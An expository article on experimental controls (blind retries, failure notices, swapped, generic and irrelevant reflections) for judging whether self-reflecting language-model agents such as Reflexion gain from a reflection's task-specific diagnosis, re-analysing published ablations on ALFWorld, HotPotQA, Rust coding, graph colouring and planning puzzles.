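# Swapped, generic and irrelevant reflections as controls for verbal reinforcement agents

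## How a reflecting agent works and what the control conditions separate

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as searching a website, editing a file or moving through a simulated house. Some of these agents improve over repeated attempts at the same task by writing reflections. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a short critique of what it did, called a reflection, then stores it and reads it at the start of the next attempt. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known agent of this kind and called the method verbal reinforcement, by analogy with reinforcement learning, which uses a numerical reward to adjust the model's weights. Verbal reinforcement does not change the weights, so everything the agent learns is in its prompt.

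When such an agent succeeds on its second attempt, the reflection may have told it what to fix, but the agent also got another try, was told that the first had failed, and had more text to read. As in a placebo-controlled drug trial, researchers separate these effects by replacing the reflection with other text, such as a critique of an unrelated task, and measuring how much of the gain remains.

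### The loop

Reflexion has three components. The actor, a language model, attempts the task and produces a trajectory, the full record of its actions and the environment's responses. The evaluator, which can be another model or a simple rule, scores the trajectory, often only as a success or failure. After a failure, the self-reflection model, also a language model, uses the trajectory and score to write a paragraph on what went wrong and what to do instead. The agent adds this paragraph to its memory, and the actor restarts the task with the memory in its prompt.

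In the notation of Shinn and colleagues, trial t produces a trajectory τ(t), and the evaluator M(e) computes its score r(t) = M(e)(τ(t)). From the trajectory and score, the self-reflection model writes a reflection sr(t), which the agent adds to its memory. The loop runs until the evaluator accepts a trajectory or the trials run out. Because prompt length is limited, the agent usually keeps only its last one to three reflections.

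One of their examples comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searches some drawers, reaches desk 1, which has both a mug and a lamp, and picks up the mug. It then walks to desk 2, which has no lamp, and twice tries to use one, but nothing happens. The trial fails. In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, notes that the lamp was on desk 1, and plans to go there first. On the second trial, it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug and switches on the lamp, completing the task.

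The reflection in this example is only partly right. The order of the search had little to do with the failure, and on the second trial the agent took the mug first anyway. The useful part was the location of the lamp. A single reflection can therefore combine a report of failure, a doubtful diagnosis, a true fact about the room and a plan, and success on the next trial does not show which of them mattered.

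The evaluator also affects the result. ALFWorld signals success but not failure, so Shinn and colleagues used a rule of thumb that made the agent stop and reflect if it kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or if it had taken more than 30 actions. For HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the correct one. Feedback based on the correct answer or a reliable checker is called oracle feedback. With oracle feedback, the agent retries only the tasks it failed, so retries can add successes but never lose any. Any kind of retry will therefore look effective, even one without reflection.

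Shinn and colleagues compared agents with and without reflection on household tasks. When the full agent would have reflected, the comparison agent just reset the room and started again. The reflecting agent did better, finishing 130 of 134 tasks, but this comparison changes everything about the memory at once.

### Where a gain on the second attempt can come from

The simplest reason a retry may succeed is chance. Language models usually sample their words, so two runs of the same prompt can differ, and an agent that failed a task once may succeed the next time without having learned anything. Under greedy decoding, where the model always emits its most probable next word, an unchanged prompt gives the same output. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the consequence in a model with half a billion parameters. When the software deleted each failed step and let the model retry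 from a clean context, 80% of its failed actions exactly repeated earlier failed ones, compared with 31% when the failure stayed in the transcript. A plain retry is therefore a fair baseline only if the sampling allows a different result.

The failure signal, meaning the information that the last attempt failed, can help even without an explanation. On a multiple-choice question, it lets the agent eliminate answers. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that an agent that never repeats an answer can solve any question with n options after n − 1 rejections. In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) suggest two possible reasons why a bare notice helps. The model may work more carefully the second time, or it may move to its second most likely answer. Neither mechanism involves understanding the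 mistake. Elimination is much less useful in the mug task, which has no short list of answers to rule out.

Extra text, regardless of its content, might change the output. It lengthens the prompt, and a heading such as "lessons from earlier attempts" could alter how the model approaches the task even with nothing useful under it. General advice such as "Plan before you act" might also have an effect. That advice applies equally to the mug task, an algebra problem and a broken program, and a person could have put it in the first prompt without waiting for a failure.

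When most people credit the reflection, they mean its diagnostic content, which describes what went wrong in this task and what to do about it. Some evidence suggests that this content does more than the failure signal. *BenchTrace* (2026) grades agents' reflections on whether they detect a failure, locate the step where it happened and diagnose its cause. Reflections that did all three correctly were associated with better avoidance of the failure later on. Detection alone did not predict avoidance, but nearly every reflection detected the failure, so there was little variation to test. A correct location alone was associated with worse avoidance. These are correlations, and an agent that diagnoses a failure well may also be facing an easier task, so experiments that swap the text are worth running.

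The last source is a leaked answer. An evaluator that knows the correct answer may pass it to the self-reflection model, and the reflection may then carry it into the next attempt. Renze and Guven gave their models the correct answer when the models wrote reflections, then blanked out answer letters and answer texts by find-and-replace. They acknowledge that explanations and step-by-step solutions still gave indirect hints. *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which uses reflections to train a model, includes a sample reflection for a geometry problem that works out the area of the triangle and ends with the answer, 6. The agent can also find the answer while reflecting, without any leak, and the second attempt then only has to copy it. One HotPotQA reflection printed by Shinn and colleagues names the military campaign that the question asks for, which the agent could have found in the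 passage in its prompt.

Copying a stored answer can have a large effect. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) compares the same stored memories on different tasks. The memories helped in 36.0% of cases where they held the task's answer, compared with 6.8% of matched control cases and 9.4% of random pairings.

### The same critique in six forms

Each control condition replaces the agent's reflection with something else and keeps the task, the model and the number of attempts the same. The table shows all six conditions for the mug task, with wording made up for illustration. The last entry is a corrected version of the reflection described above.

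| Condition | What the agent reads before its second attempt |
|---|---|
| Blind retry | Nothing new: the original prompt, unchanged |
| Failure notice | "Your last attempt at this task failed." |
| Irrelevant text | "Copper conducts heat better than steel. The island ferry leaves at noon on weekdays." |
| Generic reflection | "I failed at this task. Next time I should plan before acting, check the result of each step and keep going." |
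| Swapped reflection | "I failed to put a clean knife in the drawer, because I never washed it. The sink is beside the stove. Next time I will wash the knife there first." |
| Matched reflection | "I failed to examine the mug with the desk lamp, because I walked away from the lamp. It is on desk 1. Next time I will pick up the mug there and switch on the lamp without leaving." |

A *blind retry* is another attempt with the original prompt unchanged. Stechly and colleagues began with detailed feedback on each error, then reduced it to a statement that the previous answer was wrong, and finally used a blind retry.

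A *failure notice* reports only the failure. Liu and colleagues used a single sentence stating whether the previous attempt was correct.

*Irrelevant text* fills the slot with text that does not critique any attempt. *VibeMemBench* (2026), a test of memory in coding agents, uses four sentences about a mother who cooks dumplings, the sunny weather and a sleeping cat. In one condition of *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues filled the slot with strings of symbols.

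A *generic reflection* offers advice or encouragement that would fit any task. The version in Liu and colleagues tells the model to verify each computational step, check edge cases and make sure the answer addresses the question. Unlike the generic reflection in the table, it does not mention a failure. This difference matters when subtracting one condition's results from another's.

A *swapped reflection* is a real reflection about a different task. Liu and colleagues drew it at random from the other tasks in the same training batch and accepted a swap only if the two texts differed in length by no more than 10%. The swapped text has the same author, format and approximate length as the one it replaces. The experimenter chooses how closely related the two tasks are. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) takes its control memory from another task on the same website, and a note about that site's menus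 could well help with both. In the household, a critique of a different chore in the same room might mention that the lamp is on desk 1. Swapping reflections between closely related tasks therefore understates how much a matched reflection contributes.

A *matched reflection* is the ordinary case, a reflection about the task at hand.

### What each difference measures

On tasks that the agent failed at first, the blind-retry score measures the benefit of another attempt. Subtracting it from the failure-notice score gives the effect of the failure signal, since the two conditions differ by one sentence. Subtracting it from the irrelevant-text score gives the effect of extra text that doesn't report the failure. Subtracting the failure-notice score from the generic-reflection score gives the value of general advice, provided that both conditions report the failure. Liu and colleagues' template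 doesn't report it, so with that template the difference would combine the effects of adding advice and removing the failure signal.

Comparing matched with swapped reflections most directly tests the claim behind Reflexion. A swapped reflection still contains the words "I failed", has the tone and layout of a self-critique, and takes up the same room in the prompt, but it is about a different task. If the agent does better with matched reflections, the advantage must come from their task-specific content.

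This inference requires that the model have a reason to treat the failure in the swapped text as its own. If it reads a critique about a knife during a task about a mug, it may treat the critique as a record of another agent's failure. The swap then removes part of the failure signal along with the diagnosis. An experimenter can prevent this by putting the same sentence, "your last attempt at this task failed", above both the matched and the swapped text. Task-specific content also includes any leaked answer, so separating the answer from the diagnosis requires another condition, a matched reflection with the answer blanked out.

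The wrong text may also do harm. In *REFLEX* (2026), a critic model reads evidence about behaviour on a simulated control task. The system needed an average of 5.5 calls to reach its target with the correct evidence, 9.5 with blank evidence and 14.7 with shuffled evidence. With ten runs per condition and standard errors of 2.6 and 4.4 on the last two figures, the gap between blank and shuffled is only suggestive. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) provides clearer evidence. The experimenters replaced the state summary in an agent's prompt with made-up state in the same format and with the same length budget. The agent looked up more information in all 20 runs, and 18% more than an agent with no summary. The effect in *VibeMemBench* was milder. Three models solved between 0.7 and 3.4 percentage points fewer tasks than with the memory switched off, and all three intervals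 include zero.

A swapped reflection is full of plausible but wrong details, which seem more likely to mislead an agent than obvious nonsense. If so, the difference in performance between the matched and swapped conditions combines the benefit of the right critique with the harm of the wrong one. Comparing matched reflections with a failure notice excludes that harm, but a reflection is a paragraph and the notice is only a sentence, so a careful experiment includes both comparisons.

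The prompts should include the old attempt in every condition or in none. Gumaan studied six small models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and found that recording a failed command with its error message made the model more likely to write that command again. About 83% of the effect came from the presence of the command in the prompt, and marking it as failed did very little. The effect was weaker in larger models within a family, so it may not carry over to the biggest ones. But if a failure notice quotes the old attempt and the blind retry does not, the difference between their results combines the effect of reporting the failure with the tendency to copy.

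### Why removing the memory settles little

Many papers test a memory by deleting it and reporting the drop in the score. Deletion removes the diagnosis along with the failure signal, the general advice, the heading, the extra text and any leaked answer, so the drop measures the combined effect of losing all of them.

Zhao and colleagues show that this sum can be misleading. They studied ReasoningBank, an agent that stores short lessons from past tasks, on a set of simulated websites. Deleting the lessons lowered its success on all four groups of tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols barely changed it. A researcher who ran only the deletion test would have concluded that the agent was using the lessons' content. To help tell whether the content mattered, Zhao and colleagues also included an "empty" condition, which keeps the heading that announces a lesson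 but puts nothing beneath it.

Deleting reflections can also raise the score by removing harmful text. *Honest Lying* (2026) examines 16 household tasks on which a Reflexion agent had become stuck, writing reflections that never mentioned the right object. The agent solved none of the tasks with those reflections and two with no memory. However, a run without memory is often a separate run with different settings. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) notes that the no-memory agent in this comparison had a different number of trials from the original logs.

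### An invented example

In an invented example, an agent attempts 200 household tasks and fails 100 of them. It then gets one more attempt at each failed task under each of five separate conditions. The agent solves 20 of the failed tasks with a blind retry, 24 with a failure notice, 22 with a swapped reflection, 26 with a generic reflection and 35 with a matched reflection. Every condition tells the agent that it failed, except the blind retry, which leaves the original prompt unchanged.

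| Comparison | Tasks gained | What it licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retry alone | 20 | Another draw recovers a fifth of the failures |
| Failure notice − blind retry | 24 − 20 = 4 | The failure signal helps a little |
| Generic − failure notice | 26 − 24 = 2 | General advice adds little to the signal |
| Swapped − failure notice | 22 − 24 = −2 | A critique of another task adds nothing and may distract |
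| Matched − swapped | 35 − 22 = 13 | Content about this task matters |
| Matched − generic | 35 − 26 = 9 | Specific content beats advice that fits any task |
| Matched − blind retry | 35 − 20 = 15 | The total effect of reading the reflection |

Success on the 200 tasks rises from 50% on the first attempt to 67.5% on the second, after reflection. A blind retry alone reaches 60%, so 10 of the 17.5 points come from the extra try. Comparing only the first and second attempts would therefore overstate the effect of reflection.

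The 15 tasks that the reflection adds can be split in two ways. With the failure notice and the generic reflection as controls, 4 tasks come from the failure signal, 2 from general advice and 9 from specific content. With the swapped reflection as the control, 2 come from having a critique of the wrong task and 13 from having one of the right task. The two estimates for specific content differ by 4 because the generic reflection beats the swapped one by 4 tasks. This may be because the generic advice is useful, because the swapped details are distracting, or both. Specific content can fairly be credited with 9 to 13 of the 100 tasks, depending on the control used for comparison.

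Even that figure can't yet be credited to the diagnosis. If 5 of the successful matched reflections had stated the solution, leaked answers could account for up to 5 of the tasks. The example also has no condition with irrelevant text, so the 4 tasks credited to the failure signal might have come from adding any sentence. Differences of 2 or 4 tasks in 100 are also small enough to arise by chance.

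## The ablations in the original Reflexion paper

In 2023, Shinn and colleagues reported that Reflexion gained 22 percentage points on the household tasks of ALFWorld, 20 on HotPotQA questions and up to 11 on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The comparison agents on ALFWorld and HotPotQA could retry failed tasks without reflecting, but the comparison model on HumanEval got only one attempt, so the 11 points include any benefit of trying again.

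| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Attempts | Source of the verdict | Without → with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 134 | GPT-3 | Up to 12 trials | The environment signals success; a rule of thumb or a language model detects failure | About 75% → 97% |
| HotPotQA | 100 questions | text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Until three failures in a row | Comparison with the correct answer | 26–68% → 38–80% |
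| HumanEval | Python functions | GPT-4 | Until the agent's own tests pass or the trials run out | Up to six tests that the agent writes itself | 80% → 91% |

The ALFWorld baseline of 75% is the final score of 97% minus the reported gain. The HotPotQA ranges cover three models, each tested in two set-ups, with gains of 12 to 25 points. GPT-4 gained 12 points in both set-ups.

### Retrying household tasks without reflection

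The ALFWorld agent was built on ReAct, a method in which the model writes a short thought before each action. The baseline, a blind retry, stopped solving new tasks at about the sixth trial, while the reflecting agent continued to improve.

The 22 points are therefore a gain over retrying, but the baseline lacks everything in the memory, including plain facts about the room.

Shinn and colleagues say the memory helped the agent identify an early mistake in a long trajectory, or search a room with many drawers and shelves over several trials. The search doesn't require a diagnosis, since a list of the drawers already opened would serve the same purpose. They did not test an agent with such a list on ALFWorld.

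Reflexion also sorts the failures by type. The baseline agent often believed it was holding an object when it was not, then took a long series of pointless actions. These failures levelled off at 22%, and reflection removed almost all of them. Diagnosis of the specific mistake could explain this improvement, but a generic reflection might have fixed many of the same failures, because "check that you are holding the object" is advice that fits nearly every task in ALFWorld.

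### Remembering the last attempt on HotPotQA

When the baseline agents retried HotPotQA questions blind, none of them solved any question they had failed on the first trial, even though the model sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which lets repeated answers differ. Lucky resampling therefore explains little of Reflexion's gain on this benchmark. However, an agent that keeps giving the same wrong answer might change it for many reasons, including being told that it is wrong.

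In one of the printed examples, that information alone is enough to determine the answer. The question asks which of two musicians, Jonny Craig and Pete Doherty, has been a member of more bands. The agent answers Doherty, which is marked incorrect and leaves only Craig. On the second trial the agent concludes that Craig has been in more bands and is marked correct, although its own count of seven bands for each man doesn't support that answer.

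To isolate the reflection, Shinn and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its contribution. They gave the agent the relevant Wikipedia passage, so that it only had to reason about the text and not search for it. They then compared three agents:

- one with no memory of earlier trials
- one with the full record of its last attempt in the prompt
- one with that record and a reflection on it

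The agent with both the record of the old attempt and the reflection scored 8 points higher than the agent with only the record. This is a better test than the blind retry because both agents could see the old attempt. The printed trajectories end with a line marking the answer as incorrect, so both agents probably had the failure signal too. The reflection adds a paragraph that may contain a diagnosis, general advice or the answer itself.

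With 100 questions, 8 points is a net gain of 8 questions, but the reported figure doesn't show how many questions each agent solved that the other missed. If the reflecting agent solved 8 such questions and the other agent solved none, chance would produce a split this lopsided less than once in a hundred times. If the counts were 12 and 4, chance would do so about once in 13.

Two more of the printed reflections show why a success after a reflection is weak evidence that its diagnosis was right. One question asks what profession John Lanchester and Alan Dean Foster have in common. The agent first answers "novelist and screenwriter", though only Foster is a screenwriter. In its reflection, the agent blames its assumption that the two men had the same profession, recommends better research and suggests that they may share several professions. The correct fix was instead to drop "screenwriter",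 which the agent did on the second trial.

In the other example, the agent has to find an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* and name his best-known role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*. On the first trial it looks up Gorden Kaye, the star of the sitcom, who is not in the film's cast list, and gets the answer wrong. Its reflection then recommends searching for Gorden Kaye. On the second trial the agent looks up Sam Kelly, who is in the cast list, and answers correctly. According to the caption, the reflection led to a better search method, but the agent succeeded by searching for a different actor from the one the reflection recommended.

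### Reflection and tests on hard Rust problems

In the programming experiments, the agent gets feedback from tests it writes itself, not from an oracle. It runs its program against these tests and submits the program once they pass. A separate set of hidden tests determines the score. Wrong tests can make the agent revise a correct program, so a retry can turn a success into a failure.

On HumanEval in Python, 40% of the programs that failed the agent's tests were correct, as were 59% on MBPP, another set of Python problems. In these cases, the agent had to reflect on a bug that did not exist. Shinn and colleagues preferred this error to passing a wrong program, because the agent may notice that the test is wrong and leave its program alone, whereas it immediately submits any program that passes. On MBPP, 16% of the programs that passed were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval. Reflexion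 scored 77.1% on MBPP in Python, 3 points below a single attempt by GPT-4.

For their second ablation, Shinn and colleagues translated the 50 hardest HumanEval problems into Rust, then removed the tests in one condition and the reflections in another. They used GPT-4 in every condition.

| Version | Writes and runs tests | Reflects | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | No | No | 30 |
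| Reflection without tests | No | Yes | 26 |
| Tests without reflection | Yes | No | 30 |
| Full Reflexion | Yes | Yes | 34 |

The version without tests still wrote reflections about the right task, but it had no pass or fail result for its programs. With no signal to stop, it went through every round and damaged programs that were already correct. A pass or fail result therefore helps the agent both detect errors and leave correct programs unchanged.

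The version without reflection kept the retries, the test results and the Rust compiler's unusually detailed error messages, but it solved no more problems than a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues concluded that "blind trial and error debugging" without reflection is ineffective on hard programming tasks. These retries were not blind in the sense used here, since the model had the failure signal and the error messages. The comparison with full Reflexion is therefore demanding, because the reflection has to add something to a detailed error report.

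Its result rests on a difference of four problems, however. Even if full Reflexion solved every problem that the other version did, a split of four to none would come up by chance one time in eight. Reflecting also gives the model an extra call in which to think about the program before rewriting it. To separate the effect of the extra call from that of the diagnosis, an experimenter could have the model use the call to write general programming advice instead.

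### Where reflection did not help

In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues tried Reflexion on 100 requests and stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving. The agent did not significantly outperform the baseline that only retried, and its reflections were not helpful.

The Reflexion paper attributes this to the amount of exploration that WebShop requires. In ALFWorld, the agent can see the possible actions in its observations. Wikipedia searches tolerate imprecise wording, but a shop's search engine often returns the wrong results for an ambiguous query. The agent therefore has to try very different queries, but Reflexion tended to stay close to its first approach.

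Reflexion also did not help StarChat-beta, a weaker model, which solved 26% of the HumanEval Python problems with and without it, averaged over eight runs. Shinn and colleagues take this as a sign that useful self-correction appears only in stronger models.

Both failures are evidence against the idea that any critique-like text helps any agent. The WebShop agent had another try, a failure signal and a reflection in its memory, and still did not improve. But the failures don't show that good reflections help because they diagnose the mistake. An agent that cannot find the right product, or a model that cannot write the program, might have failed even with an excellent critique.

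### What the comparisons leave untested

The reflecting agents differ from their baselines in several ways at once. The table shows what both agents in each comparison had and what only the better-equipped agent had.

| Comparison | Difference | Both sides had | Only one side had |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: retries with and without reflection | 22 points | Another try | Failure signal, extra text, general advice, facts about the room, diagnosis |
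| HotPotQA: retries with and without reflection | 12–25 points | Another try | Failure signal, extra text, general advice, answers found while reflecting, diagnosis |
| HotPotQA: last attempt with and without reflection | 8 points | Another try, the old attempt and probably the failure signal | Extra text, general advice, answers found while reflecting, diagnosis |
| Rust: tests with and without reflection | 8 points | Another try, failure signal, error messages | Extra text, an extra model call, general advice, diagnosis |
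| Rust: reflection with and without tests | 16 points | Another try, reflections | Test results and a signal to stop |

Shinn and colleagues did not run a condition with a swapped reflection, a generic reflection or irrelevant text. Whenever they removed the diagnosis, they also removed at least the extra text and the general advice. Their experiments support the claim that, on some tasks, retrying with reflections works better than retrying without them. The results on HotPotQA and the Rust problems also suggest that adding reflections to a record of the failed attempt helps more than the record alone, though the samples were small.

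The Reflexion paper describes the reflection as a "semantic gradient signal" that gives the agent a concrete direction for improvement, much as a gradient in ordinary training shows which way to adjust the weights. A reflection swapped in from another task would remove that direction. The experiments had already produced a reflection for every failed trial, so the researchers could have tested this by shuffling the reflections between tasks and rerunning the next trial.

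### Reflexion as a baseline in 2026

Researchers often use Reflexion as a baseline for newer agents, so how they set it up affects what readers conclude about reflection. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) compares Reflexion with the paper's own agent, which runs experiments and stores what it learns as written skills. The main test is a set of simulated physics puzzles in which the agent places a red ball so that the resulting collisions achieve a goal, such as making a catapult throw a green ball onto a target. The agent can simulate a placement and observe the result before trying another.

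The ReAct baseline gets one trial per puzzle layout, and Reflexion gets two. If the first trial fails, another instance of the model reads the full record of it and writes at most five sentences on the strategy, the specific reason it failed and one concrete change to try. The software puts this text in the prompt for the second trial, and a success on either trial counts. If an error leaves the reflection empty, the second trial is a rerun of ReAct.

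That fallback is a blind retry. Running it for every failed layout would have shown how much a second trial helps on its own, but the paper compares one trial without reflection to two trials with reflection.

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, two independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². ReAct solved 11% of the catapult layouts, so two attempts could reach 1 − 0.89², or 20.8%. This is a ceiling for a blind retry at that success rate, because layouts differ in difficulty and a hard one is still hard the second time. The last column applies the same calculation to each reported result, which is an average over repeated runs on 50 layouts.

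| Puzzle and model | ReAct, one trial | Reflexion, two trials | Ceiling for two ReAct trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catapult, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 21.3% | 20.8% |
| Pass the parcel, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.0% | 32.0% | 36.0% |
| Down to earth, Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3% | 76.0% | 86.5% |
| Two body problem, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 27.9% | 22.6% |
| Down to earth, Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 2.0% | 15.9% |
| Two body problem, Qwen2.5-3B | 7.3% | 8.0% | 14.1% |

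Reflexion nearly doubled the success rate on the catapult, but its score is about what two reruns could reach by luck. It clearly exceeds the ceiling for blind retries only on the two body problem with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, by under three layouts in 50. A real blind retry would probably score below that ceiling, so the reflections may well have helped, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

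The length of the trials is another complication. Chandra and colleagues give ReAct 25 turns, each consisting of one thought and one action, but their descriptions of Reflexion are inconsistent. They say in one place that each trial lasts 12 turns and in another that the second trial allows a fresh 25. The averages suggest 12. Reflexion failed on 79% of the catapult layouts and used an average of 20.4 turns per layout across both trials combined. If both trials had allowed 25 turns, the failures alone would have brought the average to about 39, assuming that the agent used all its turns when it failed, as ReAct nearly always did.

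Shorter trials would also explain the drop on the "down to earth" puzzle with the smallest model. A second trial cannot undo a success in the first, so extra attempts of full length should not lower the score except by chance. If the trials were shorter, the comparison is between one long trial and two short ones with a similar total number of turns. On the catapult, Reflexion used 3.43 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, compared with 5.66 million for ReAct. Its second trial also starts without a dozen failed placements in the prompt. Gumaan found that small models tend to repeat failed commands in their prompt, so the fresh start could itself account for part of the gain.

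Chandra and colleagues also tested Reflexion on games in which the agent plays the same hidden puzzle three times. In Mastermind, the player guesses a secret code and gets feedback on each guess. The ordinary agent kept the whole conversation from one round to the next, while Reflexion kept only a written lesson. With GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model, the ordinary agent solved 10.0% of the codes in the first round and Reflexion solved 11.7%. In the third round, the ordinary agent solved 65.0% and Reflexion 13.3%. The old guesses and their feedback narrow down the code, and a short lesson leaves out most of that information. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, Reflexion did slightly better than the ordinary agent in the third round, 32.5% to 28.3%.

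The HotPotQA ablation added the reflection to the record of the last attempt, while here the reflection replaced the record. A study that reports only "with Reflexion" and "without Reflexion" can therefore be measuring the effect of losing the record as much as the value of the reflection.

Chandra and colleagues tested the content of their own agent's memory by swapping in skills learned on a different puzzle, but they did not run the same swap on the Reflexion baseline. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 50.0% to 9.3% on the two body problem, slightly below the 12.0% it scored with no stored skills. On "down to earth" it fell from 76.9% to 27.9%, compared with 63.3% with no stored skills, so the wrong skills lowered its score by more than the right ones had raised it.

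## Repeated attempts with a reliable checker and no critique

With a reliable checker, retrying without critique can raise the score, so reflections are useful only if they raise it more than the same number of retries without critique.

### How extra attempts raise the score

The calculation for two attempts at the physics puzzles extends to any number. If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the agent's chance of solving the task is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

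With *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 5, all five attempts fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the agent succeeds about 67% of the time. The model and prompt are unchanged. The gain depends on the checker, because an agent that submitted one of its five answers at random would still succeed only 20% of the time.

Retrying usually helps less on a real benchmark than it would if every task were equally hard. An agent with an average success rate of 20% might have a 20% chance on every task, in which case five attempts raise the rate to 67%. If it has a 40% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, five attempts raise the rate to only 46%. If it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, retrying adds nothing.

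Attempts at a single task can also depend on each other, because an agent that can see its earlier answers may avoid or copy them. The sampling temperature matters too. Potamitis and Arora (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, tested its effect on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o-mini, writing out its reasoning and retrying the puzzles it had failed, solved more puzzles at each higher temperature. At a temperature of 1.0, it had solved all 100 after spending half its budget.

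### Colouring graphs with true, false and missing feedback

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, compared feedback with blind retries on graph colouring. The model must colour each point in a network, using a limited number of colours, so that no two connected points match. They generated 100 networks of 10 to 17 points. A short program can check a colouring by looking at each connection in turn.

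After each wrong answer, GPT-4 received feedback and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The prompt included all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. In the blind-retry condition, GPT-4 instead produced 15 separate answers to the original prompt, and the program accepted any correct one.

| What GPT-4 read after a wrong colouring | Who decided when to stop | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one attempt only) | – | 16% |
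| Its own critique | GPT-4 | 1% |
| Its own critique | The program | 40% |
| A failure notice | The program | Nearly 40% |
| The first error | The program | Nearly 40% |
| Every error | The program | Nearly 40% |
| Nothing (15 separate answers) | The program | 40% |

GPT-4's critiques were mostly wrong. In a separate test on 500 colourings, it correctly explained an error only about a quarter of the time, and it often objected to connections that did not exist. When GPT-4 also decided when to stop, it produced a correct colouring for 40 of the networks but never recognised any of them as correct. Its only success came on the last round, when the run ended.

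The 40% in the third row comes from rescoring the same runs as if the program had stopped them at the first correct colouring. Under this scoring, mostly false critiques did as well as a complete and accurate list of errors, so the content of the critiques seems to have made little difference. The false critiques resemble swapped reflections, since they have the form of a diagnosis but much of their content is wrong.

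The comparison with blind retries is less controlled, because the feedback runs used a temperature of 0 and kept the old answers in the prompt, while the 15 separate answers used a temperature of 1.0 and no history. The scores could therefore be equal because feedback helped but less varied answers hurt by a similar amount.

### Game of 24 and planning

In 2024, Stechly and colleagues extended the test to Game of 24 and two planning problems, again with GPT-4 and 100 problems in each set. In Blocksworld, the model plans a series of moves to rearrange a pile of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure but different words, so an action might be called "succumb" and require a property called "pain". Reliable software checked every answer and wrote the feedback, except in the self-critique condition.

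| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique, GPT-4 as checker | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Failure notice | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| First error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| All errors | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Blind retry, 15 attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Blind retry, 25 attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
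| Most common of 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Scores fell as the feedback became more detailed, from 38% to 37% to 34% on graph colouring and from 10% to 8% to 6% on Mystery Blocksworld. Each drop totals four problems in 100, which could easily be chance. With samples this size, the experiment could also miss a real benefit of several points.

Blocksworld is a clear exception. Naming the first error raised the score to 87%, from 60% with only a failure notice. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, even if the failure notice had solved all 13 problems that the more detailed feedback missed. The detailed feedback also beat 25 blind retries by 15 percentage points. These results do not fit Stechly and colleagues' statement that there was "very little difference" between the levels of feedback.

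In both versions of Blocksworld, the feedback names the failed action and the condition it did not meet. GPT-4 benefited from this feedback when it was about blocks, but not when it used disguised terms. A correct diagnosis may therefore help only if the model understands the problem well enough to act on it.

A published Game of 24 run shows that accurate feedback can help very little. GPT-4 needed seven rounds of feedback to make 24 from 1, 1, 4 and 6, which only have to be multiplied together. The software reported three malformed expressions and one with the wrong numbers, then reported that the next answer came to 15. The following attempts came to 18 and 17.

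Blind retries also fell well short of the formula. With a 5% chance on every Game of 24 puzzle, 15 independent attempts would solve 54% of them, but GPT-4 solved 28%. With 150 attempts, the formula gives almost 100%, but GPT-4 reached 70%. On graph colouring, the formula gives 93% after 15 attempts, but the actual score was 40%, and ten more attempts raised it by only four points. This would happen if a few problems were easy and many were nearly impossible. The calculation is rough because the single-attempt score may come from a different temperature.

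The last row of the table shows why the checker matters. Choosing the most common of 15 answers barely improved on a single attempt, so the correct answers gained from extra attempts were usually in the minority. GPT-4 was a poor substitute for the checker on graph colouring, where it rejected 113 of 118 correct answers. On Game of 24, asking it to reason step by step before judging an answer cut its wrongful rejections from 21% to 4%. The score for the whole self-critique loop rose from 3% to 32%, although the new prompt may also have improved the critiques.

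### How far the puzzle results reach

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. Their results support this for GPT-4 on three of the four problem sets, but Reflexion works in a different setting.

A puzzle prompt contains all the information needed to find the answer. In the mug task, however, the agent learned where the lamp was during its first attempt, and a blind retry would lose that information. The puzzle loops also revise an answer to one problem with the old answers in view, rather than restarting an environment with only a written lesson.

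The software's feedback also differed from an agent's reflection in that it listed errors without proposing a plan, whereas a reflection usually includes a plan for the next attempt. If an error list doesn't help, that is therefore weak evidence that a good plan wouldn't help.

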